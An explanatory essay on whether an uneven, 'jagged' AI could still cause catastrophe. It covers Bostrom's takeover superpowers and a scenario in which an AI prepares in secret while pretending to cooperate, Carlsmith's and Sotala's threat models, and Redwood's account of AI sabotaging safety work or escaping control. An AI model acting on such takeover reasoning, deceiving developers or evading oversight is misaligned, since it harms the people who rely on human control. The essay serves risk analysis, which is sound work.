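# Would an advanced AI that is bad at a basic skill still be dangerous?

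## What it means for an advanced AI to be bad at a basic skill

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often do better than any person at some tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A few months later, as Metz recounts in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026), a Sri Lankan software engineer named Anuradha Weeraman told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They recommended walking, which would have left the car behind. AI systems have since improved a lot at what they do best. By late November 2026, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick had reported in *The Organizational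 AI Gap* (2026) that a mathematician working with the AI company Anthropic's newest model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Current AI systems are much better at some skills than others, and the first ones that count as general intelligence will probably be uneven too. Such an AI might outdo experts at mathematics or programming but fail at something most adults do without thinking. People discussing catastrophic risk from AI often imagine a system that outperforms humans at everything. Would an uneven one be much safer?

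### Terms

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though it need not be equally good at all of it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, requiring an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and requires a score of 100 percent, so by this definition an AGI can't have a serious cognitive weakness. Looser definitions allow such a weakness. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer, and such an AI could still be very bad at a few things.

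A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human experts. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication, so a superhuman system need not be good at anything else. A weakness is a skill at which an AI does worse than an ordinary adult, however good it is at other things. There is a wide range between these levels, where an AI beats the ordinary adult but loses to the expert, and performance in that range is easy to mistake for a weakness.

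Researchers usually call an AI's uneven ability "jaggedness", meaning a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the usual human one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. People's abilities are also uneven, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with large groups of people and counts a model as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human ones.

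Three more terms describe what might go wrong. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A takeover happens when one or more AIs gain power that people cannot take back. Misuse happens when a person uses an AI to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, and divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control. A weakness in a basic skill may affect these risks differently. A person misusing an AI can supply whatever it lacks, such as physical labor, while a misaligned AI acting against people's wishes would have to find help or do without. When the problem is unreliability, the weakness itself may cause the harm.

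### "Basic" is a human standard

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so thoroughly that people use them without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and on his account it feels hard because humans are still bad at it.

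Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested the claim. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs. Researchers ignore these two groups because they find them uninteresting. They are left with tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so a negative relation is bound to appear. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, since reasoning may depend on abilities that evolved earlier and not be separable from them. He notes that computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until a breakthrough around 2012 and 2013, and that the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough largely existed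 before Moravec's book came out.

The objection seriously weakens the paradox as a forecasting rule. It does much less to weaken the more modest claim that how easy a skill is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for a machine, and only that claim matters here. If anything, Narayanan's argument strengthens the modest claim, because on his view human ease predicts nothing in either direction. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" for much the same reason, since a model looks jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours.

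An adult who could not work out that a car has to be at the garage to be repaired would probably struggle with a great deal else. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, observes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in today's AI. An AI's failure at a basic task is therefore much weaker evidence than a person's would be that it cannot do anything very dangerous.

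### Four kinds of weakness

An AI may fail at a task for quite different reasons, and the reason affects how easily anyone could put the failure right.

Sometimes an AI is bad at a skill because it lacks knowledge. Language models learn mostly from digital text and images, and Metz points out that the internet records what people do online far better than what happens in the physical world. The AI can look up missing information if it's written down somewhere, but otherwise someone has to find it out, which can be slow however clever the AI is. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where the limits of existing knowledge hold back both machines and doctors.

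An AI can also have the knowledge a task requires but fail to use it reliably. The chatbots that told Weeraman to walk could presumably have explained, if asked, that a mechanic needs to have the car at the shop, but they did not apply that knowledge when advising him. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes such errors as "local" and "opaque": a model answers one prompt correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same, and a user can hardly tell beforehand which it will be. Mitchell describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, about a boy picking kiwis over three days, they added that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. All the models in the 2025 study did substantially worse on the altered problems.

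Those models are old by now, but the general difficulty remained in February 2026. The International AI Safety Report concluded that month that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. An unreliable skill may still work well where the AI can check the result and try again, but be useless where the first attempt has to succeed.

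A third possibility is that the AI lacks a whole faculty. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Giving such a system facts does not fix this, because it cannot retain them from one session to the next. The tests are designed to measure the underlying ability, so they avoid tasks that a system could solve with a compensating strategy. They show that GPT-5 lacked human-like memory, but not how well it would have done a job that people do from memory if it had a well-kept notebook.

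*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) also discusses metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own performance and correcting mistakes. It lets people recover when mistakes accumulate, even in tasks where a machine does each step better. It also lets them compensate for other weaknesses, as when a student who procrastinates gets a D and then works twice as hard. A gap in metacognition may therefore limit an AI more than a gap of similar size in another skill, because an AI that doesn't notice a failure won't try to work around it.

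Finally, an AI may have no means of acting physically. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left motor skills out of their definition because they wanted to measure the mind and not its actuators, and Mollick's definition also excludes the physical world. For most of the field's history, AI lacked both motor skills and a body, but that is changing. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, including on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. In the company's video, robots controlled by the model solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat other leading models and most systems designed specifically for robotics. These results seem to support Narayanan's warning, ten months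 earlier, that Moravec's paradox gave false comfort about robots. The weakness is now partly that the AI lacks a body, which people can provide.

### A measure of unevenness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a three-step calculation that turns a model's profile into a single number, the jaggedness index.

The first puts every task on a common human scale. Take the model's score x, subtract the average human score μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average:

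z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 0 means the model does as well as the average person in the comparison group. A score of 1 means it does one standard deviation better than that average, which is better than roughly 84 percent of the group if human scores follow a bell curve.

The second step clips extreme z-scores at a limit C. The paper suggests C = 3, so every score above 3 becomes 3 and every score below −3 becomes −3. Without clipping, one vastly superhuman result would outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do might yield an infinite score.

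The third step takes the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ − z̄′)² ]

The index J runs from 0, for a model that stands in the same position relative to people on every task, up to C.

The paper gives an example with two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics competition whose entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41 percent, for a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores average 0.49 and each is about 1.50 from that mean, so the index is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME 2025 and 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

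| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and also smoother, because its visual reasoning improved by more than its mathematics did.

Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method and wisely leave serious measurement to later work, since two tasks can show very little. With N = 2, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, so it doesn't measure how low the lower one is. Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91 doesn't indicate a weakness here, because the model scores above the human average on both tests. A model that was equally bad at everything would have an index of 0. Assessing danger therefore requires the score on each task as well as the index.

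The tests also have ceilings. A model that answered every question correctly on both would get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, giving an index of about 0.47, even though neither test could detect any remaining gap. Neither z-score can reach 3, so the clipping there has no effect, and an AI capable of research mathematics would look the same on the AIME as a very good contestant. The two z-scores are also not quite comparable, because the mathematics average comes from people who enter a selective competition and the visual average from a much more ordinary sample. Both models also worked without tools, whereas real systems can usually run code and search the web. The paper suggests that measuring whole systems, including their tools, may be more informative.

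Most importantly, AIME and ARC test very few of an AI's abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. Their strongest abilities include semantic memory (general factual knowledge), language and social cognition, and their weakest include action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight). The systems differ in overall level, but the order of their strengths is largely the same. A weakness in planning seems to matter much more to the risk of takeover than a weakness in ARC's coloured puzzles, but an index built on AIME and ARC would hardly show it.

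### The best models in late 2026

Mollick has used the phrase "Jagged AGI" since April 2025, when he applied it to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He considered these models superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be trusted. In November 2026, after using Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release, he called it "almost" AGI, but still jagged. He wrote that the gaps in its abilities were no longer simple errors or invented facts, and that he found them harder to describe.

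His trials give some idea of both sides. He asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and he could find no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the device, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time. He then asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his attention a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives about coming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. It estimated a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped before finding out whether Fable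 could run the business, partly because he feared it would take customers' money and deliver something poor. He suspected that a few hours of human work a week would make up for what Fable could not do.

Fable's clearest weaknesses appeared in a literary project. Mollick asked it for an engaging reconstruction of a notoriously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Mollick checked the scholarship himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. When he told Fable to make it beautiful, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident readings without considering what Auden himself had said. Each fault took minutes to fix once Mollick had pointed it out, but Fable did not notice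 any of them itself.

Some of this may not count as weakness in the strict sense. No ordinary adult could have built the course, but most would probably have noticed that the first version was dull. The AI didn't notice, which fits the worry about metacognition fairly well. Mollick is unsure whether the AI has bad taste, its taste simply differs from his, or his instructions were at fault. His evidence is also one person's account of a handful of projects, with no comparison group. The educational technologist Stephen Downes found the demonstration convincing but said the model cost too much for him to try the same things.

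AI is also limited when many people work together. In his later essay, Mollick calls it a "single-player" technology because one person directs one AI or many agents, so a company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI simply has 10,000 private accounts. This limitation may come as much from how companies design the products as from what the models cannot do.

Mollick ended his account of Fable by wondering "a bit anxiously" how long this phase will last, a line that Downes (2026) picked out in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Morris and colleagues allow for two opposed answers. One is that a sufficiently advanced AI will teach itself whatever skills it lacks, if developers haven't already added them, so any protection a weakness gives is brief. The other is that an AI with deep gaps will keep needing people to fill them, which makes it harder for the AI to escape their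 control and gives them more time.

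## Which skills an AI would need to cause a catastrophe

A weakness makes an AI safer only if the harm depends on the missing skill. An AI that can't tell a dull website from a good one might still hack a bank. Testing this means picking a particular harm, listing the ways an AI could cause it, and checking whether all of them require the skill. If even one doesn't, the weakness reduces the AI's options but doesn't rule out the harm.

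Many supposed limits of AI are not limits on the skills it would need to cause a catastrophe. Critics often say that language models have no emotions, or that they don't really understand what they write. Programs with neither quality have beaten professional players at the strategy game StarCraft, so neither seems necessary for outmanoeuvring a human opponent, at least in a game. The essay *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* argues that fears of catastrophe are based on what a system can do, whether or not it has "real understanding".

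The test also makes "human-level AI" a less important milestone than it sounds, because an AI could become dangerous before it matched people at everything. Skills improve at different speeds. By the time an AI reaches human level at the last skill a dangerous plan requires, it will probably be far above human level at the other required skills and still below it at some skills the plan doesn't need.

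Nobody has a complete list of dangerous plans. If people have missed some, a low score on a skill that seems essential will falsely reassure them. If catastrophe requires a skill that nobody thinks to measure, an uneven AI may happen to lack it and be safer than it looks. The test is better at showing that a weakness doesn't guarantee safety than at showing that it does, because the first takes only one plausible plan that avoids the skill, while the second would mean checking every plan.

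### Three lists of dangerous skills

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to list these skills in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, naming six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter that lists them, gives a use for each.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
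| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, influencing what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

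Bostrom counts an AI's skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. An AI could be a better hacker than any human and still not have a hacking superpower, if all the world's defenders working together could match it.

Some of the six skills can substitute for each other. Hacking and social manipulation are both ways to escape human control, so an AI that was very bad at persuading people might still escape by breaking into computers. Strategizing is harder to replace, because the AI needs it to decide how to use the other skills.

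Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then comes to contribute more to its own improvement than the researchers do, perhaps gaining whatever superpowers it lacked. Next, it prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative. Finally, it acts openly. By the last stage it may well have all six superpowers, but it could start with only intelligence amplification if that skill can produce the others.

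He also argued that a "wise singleton" could take over much of the accessible universe even if it were strong in only a few narrow areas. A wise singleton is patient, careful about risks to its own survival, internally coordinated and free of opponents. An early AGI would have opponents, so we can infer little from his claim about whether it could defeat them despite its weaknesses.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the guide, doubted that more intelligence brings proportionally more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not proportionally more powerful. His objection seems right if intelligence is treated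 as a single quantity, which makes it more important to ask which particular skills bring power.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) imagined a "dumb" AGI with only the abilities needed to take over the world. It would be as worrying as a superintelligence, despite being unimpressive in many areas. He called these abilities "crucial capabilities" and focused on three that could do great damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. In his chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he adds that they could emerge anywhere between today's "narrow AI" and full superintelligence.

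Sotala thinks one crucial capability may be enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe, partly because he also counts harms short of takeover. Bostrom wrote of a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world completely. Sotala added a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI that devastated humanity and destroyed itself in the process would have had only a major advantage, and it would not have needed any skill at governing afterwards.

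How skilled an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on how well others can defend against it. For instance, the better the world's defences against biological attack, the more biological skill an AI would need to pose a major risk. The skill required also depends on how much authority the AI has. Sotala notes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence.

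An AI may also need fewer skills if people do some of the work for it. An AI that its developers keep under strict control has to be good at escaping, but Sotala lists several reasons why they might simply release it. They may want to beat their competitors, feel confident that it is safe, or believe that it deserves freedom. Criminals might also release one, as might someone who is dying and has little to lose. An AI could even gain control while still confined, without hacking anything, if it officially only advised a company but had always been right and no employee dared to overrule it.

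Even one overwhelming skill may not be enough if people have time to respond. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader feared an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before tolerating this. If so, the AI would also need to foresee the reaction and prevent it, which takes strategy or political influence. Each of Sotala's three capabilities could more plausibly lead to catastrophe on its own, because an attack can do much of its damage before anyone responds.

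Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks for a combination. An AI has "advanced capabilities", in his terms, if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. It needn't be good at all of these, and it could consist of many smaller systems working together. But a dangerous system must also have two further properties:

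- Agentic planning means making plans from a model of the world and carrying them out to achieve objectives. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it uses such plans to choose its own actions.
- Strategic awareness means that the model of the world is good enough to show what gaining power would achieve. The system could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its world is a board.

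On Carlsmith's account, an AI could be dangerous without most of the skills that bring power, but not without planning and strategic awareness. He deliberately sets a low threshold that is closer to necessary for danger than sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both.

He also explains that planning matters so much because a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. People should usually be able to notice and correct the problem before it becomes catastrophic. This is a good reason to care more about a weakness in planning than about one in persuasion, for example, since hacking or money might substitute for persuasion.

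None of the three lists includes everyday failures such as bad taste or clumsy hands, but some everyday failures may still matter. The lists consist of accomplishments, and many known weaknesses are in the abilities that those accomplishments depend on. For example, an AI that can't remember what it learned last week may be a poor strategist as a result. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI probably needs some minimum of memory or planning ability to have much impact, however good it is at mathematics.

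### How much difference one weak step makes

A simple calculation shows why people disagree about this. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a plan for takeover has six steps, the AI has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each, and the steps are independent, which means that success at one tells us nothing about success at another. The plan works only if every step does, so the chances multiply:

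0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Now make the AI very bad at one step, with a 0.1 chance of success:

0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

The AI is still excellent at the other five steps, but its chance of success has fallen by almost 90%. Anyone who thinks of takeover as one long plan will therefore find a serious weakness very reassuring.

That result assumes that the AI gets one attempt. If it can try ten times, it fails overall only if it fails every time:

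1 − (1 − 0.06)¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

It also assumes that the AI has only one plan. Suppose it has three, each with six steps at 0.9. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.47³, or about 0.90. If only one of the three requires the weak skill, this becomes:

1 − 0.47² × 0.94 ≈ 0.79

The weakness makes one plan very unlikely to work, but it hardly changes the chance that at least one of the three succeeds. If all three plans required the skill, that chance would be only 0.17.

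| Situation | Chance without the weakness | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, one attempt | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| One plan, ten attempts | over 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Three plans, one needing the weak skill | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Three plans, all needing the weak skill | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The answer depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is false in several ways that change the answer in different directions.

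Repeated attempts help much more when a weakness comes from unreliability than when it comes from a missing ability. A 0.1 chance of success may mean that the AI gets the step right one time in ten, and then ten attempts help a lot. But it may instead express our own uncertainty, with a 0.1 chance that the AI can do the step at all and a 0.9 chance that it never will. Ten attempts then leave the total chance of success at only about 0.1, because an AI that lacks the ability fails every time.

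A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. If half of the failures led people to shut the AI down for good, ten possible attempts would give it a 0.11 chance of success instead of 0.46. A hacker can often try to break into a hundred systems without anyone noticing, but an AI that fails to seize a government probably won't get another chance.

The chances of success at each step of a plan are related too. The essay on capabilities and intelligence says that an AI could acquire long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception separately, but that they are likely to develop together because all of them probably improve as models get larger. If an AI good enough for one step were always good enough for the rest, the whole plan would have about a 0.9 chance of success instead of 0.53. But a plan may also need a weak skill more than once. If every step needed careful planning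 and the AI had only a 0.1 chance of managing it each time, the plan would have a one-in-a-million chance of success.

An AI's alternative plans for causing a catastrophe may depend on the same skill. Perhaps it could get rich, hack a military network or win over a political movement, but each plan requires it to stay unnoticed for months. If it is bad at that, all three plans fail.

Carlsmith uses a better way to multiply probabilities in his own argument, which has six premises. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. This allows one premise to be evidence about the next, because the chance of A and B together is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, whether or not they are independent. From these rough guesses, he arrived at about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he raised to more than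 10 percent a year later.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors together in a single formula, because different routes to disaster have different requirements. They also separate human extinction from the collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment. An extinction scenario needs an explanation of why scattered populations would all die. Disempowerment could happen gradually, as people hand over decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. An AI that couldn't plan an attack might still be quite capable of causing disempowerment.

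A low chance of success might not stop an AI from trying to take over. Sotala describes a world in which several AIs each suspect that another will soon become more powerful. One of them might act early, despite poor odds, because it expects its chances to get worse. Even a failed attempt could kill a great many people.

### When a person supplies what the AI lacks

In misuse, unlike in a takeover, a person supplies the goal, plan, money and physical labor, so the AI only has to do what that person couldn't do alone.

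Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* uses biological weapons as its main example. An expert who wanted to develop a new one would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, not an AGI. The article says such a model might seem unintelligent in most respects, but "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly." It accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, but predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

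Dangerous tools that cannot plan already exist. The Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and people did all of the strategic thinking. An AI with no strategic awareness could be a similar but much more flexible tool.

Morris and colleagues appear to disagree about the biological case. They write that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill, and that planning a biological attack requires both reasoning and knowledge of the field, working together. The two claims can both be true, because the person and the AI need all the skills only between them. The expert in Transformer's example already has most of them. A malicious novice would need an AI that could also plan the work, explain it and notice mistakes. An AI's weaknesses therefore offer some protection against the least skilled people, but much less against the most skilled, who are fewer.

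Relying on a person has drawbacks for the attacker. People have to communicate with each other and buy things, which leaves evidence for the police to find, and one person can direct only so many AIs at once. But these limits come from the people involved, so making the AI's skills more uneven doesn't make the limits stricter.

The evidence is best for hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute described tests on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network in which an AI can try to break through the defences). The range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute reported the first success by any model on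 a range that simulated a small, weakly defended company.

The newer of the two successful models took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer. It said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach that threshold is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

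This makes misuse worrying, since a person needs to supply only a goal and a few hundred dollars. The public versions have safeguards that the institute switched off for the test, so an attacker would have to get past those or obtain a model without them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test also differed from a real attack because no security team was watching the network and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

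The results are weaker evidence about takeover, because there were no defenders and a model that was terrible at avoiding attention could have got the same perfect score. They also don't show that a single narrow skill is enough. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its ranges. That looks more like the combination of skills that Morris and colleagues describe than like one narrow skill.

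### Why an uneven AI might still be less dangerous

The best argument for taking some comfort from an AI's weaknesses comes from Morris and colleagues, who argue that an AI with deep gaps will keep needing people to fill them. Such an AI may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields, so people are arguably less likely to lose control of it than of an AI that is equally good at everything. They say this possibility needs research, and they warn that a narrow system with poor awareness of its situation may pose other risks, including accidents.

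Whether an AI's need for human help makes it safer depends on which skills it lacks. People asked to check its strategy would have a chance to refuse, while people asked only to judge whether its websites are attractive would have almost none. The helper must also be someone who would object, and a person misusing the AI to cause harm would not.

Under their safety policies, AI companies mostly watch for sudden strength in dangerous areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. Morris and colleagues advise watching the floor too, meaning the level an AI reaches across all the skills measured, including its worst. A higher floor gives dangerous specialised abilities more to build on, and it may mean the AI is becoming robust enough to carry out a complex plan from start to finish. So a model that suddenly stopped making silly mistakes would be a warning sign, even if its best scores had hardly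 changed.

This is sensible, but a low floor doesn't show that an AI is safe. The floor is the lowest score across all measured skills, including ones that no dangerous plan needs, so a single irrelevant weakness can keep it low while all the relevant skills improve. An AI might remain unable to draw a convincing hand or judge a poem while becoming excellent at planning, memory and hacking. A better test of whether an AI could carry out a particular plan would be its lowest score among the skills that plan requires.

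The dependence test only covers whether a harmful plan needs a skill, but a weakness can also affect whether an AI wants to cause harm and whether it gets the opportunity. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research separates these possibilities and gives three reasons why more capable AIs carry more risk.

An AI that is good at reasoning in ways people can't read is more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone detecting it or training it out. Redwood uses "serious misalignment" to mean that an AI strategically deceives its developers and works against them. An AI that is bad at this hidden reasoning would be safer, even if it were brilliant at everything else.

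The more capable an AI is, the more people use it and the more freedom they give it. At present, people keep AIs out of many high-stakes jobs and check their work where mistakes would be serious, mostly because the AIs aren't good enough to be trusted. A weakness can therefore protect people even if no takeover plan requires the missing skill. If an AI sometimes gives absurd advice about ordinary errands, a company may hesitate to let it run a power station. That protection ends if the company stops being cautious, and it may reasonably decide that failing at errands has nothing to do with running a power station.

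The third reason is that capable AIs can gain power more easily, which Redwood divides into three situations. An AI might quietly sabotage computer security or safety research while doing its assigned job. It might escape its developers' control. After escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity to take over, and Redwood stresses that this would be hard even if its developers had been completely reckless. The same weakness may matter very differently in each situation. An AI that can't manage a long political struggle would struggle to outcompete humanity, but it could still ruin a safety experiment it was asked to program.

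Redwood also gives rough estimates of the risk at a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AIs that triple the pace of AI research and development would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of takeover. The estimate rises to about 5 percent at ten times the pace, and to 25 percent for AIs just able to automate the research fully. These are guesses, and Redwood says they depend heavily on the exact properties of the systems. The scale measures how much an AI speeds up AI research, so an AI could reach the top of it while remaining very bad at skills that the research doesn't use.

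## How an AI can work around a skill it lacks

An AI that lacks a skill may still be able to reach a goal that seems to require it, by substituting a stronger skill, a tool, a person or another AI. Substitution makes the weakness less of a safeguard than it appears, although every kind of substitute fails in some circumstances.

### A stronger skill or a tool

Chess programs made up for weaker judgement with search. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Kasparov could consider only a tiny fraction of that number, though he was almost certainly better at judging any one of them. Go programs later beat the best human players despite a weakness of their own, a blind spot that amateurs could exploit.

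The same method could work outside games. An AI with poor taste in research questions might try every promising question at once and keep whatever works. This requires attempts that take few resources and a reliable way to recognise success. A chess program has both, because the rules specify exactly what each move does and who has won. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on how an AI might take over, expects surprising new strategies in code and games, which computers can simulate. It doubts that an AI could predict the world well enough to start a civil war in Brazil through a series of odd little actions. Search should therefore be a much better substitute for judgement in hacking than in politics.

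Tools can also take over tasks that an AI does badly. A language model that makes arithmetic mistakes can write a short program to do the sum, if it has access to the tool, notices that it needs it and uses it correctly. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested how well AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) decide when to use tools. Their decisions got worse when a tool was available but unnecessary, and a model could answer correctly while still making calls it didn't need. Those calls waste time, but an AI that uses a calculator too often still gets its sums right. The problem is more serious when using the tool requires the missing skill. For example, software that finds a button on the screen doesn't help an AI that can't click accurately.

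### A person

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent gains all the physical abilities of the people it hires, such as driving cars and moving objects. AI agents have already got people to do tasks for them, with mixed results.

In the AI Village, a public experiment, several AI models each have a computer and internet access, and they share a chat. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that four of them spent part of 2025 writing a story and organising an in-person event to celebrate it. They wanted 100 guests and got about 25. The recap adds that they had imagined a 93-person email list. When the Village's agents later had to get a park cleaned, 13 volunteers signed up. But AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* credits the first documented cleanup to an outsider in Philadelphia who had read the agents' articles and acted on their own initiative.

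In a more impressive example, the start-up Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let an AI agent named Luna run it. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna "knew that she needed" human staff, so it advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers, and that the agent running the company's café recruited for a barista in much the same way. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop's attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

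Luna recognised which tasks it could not do and found people to do them. But the business was legal and operated openly, and Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. An AI with a secret plan would have to set up its own company, deceive an existing one, or hire people some other way.

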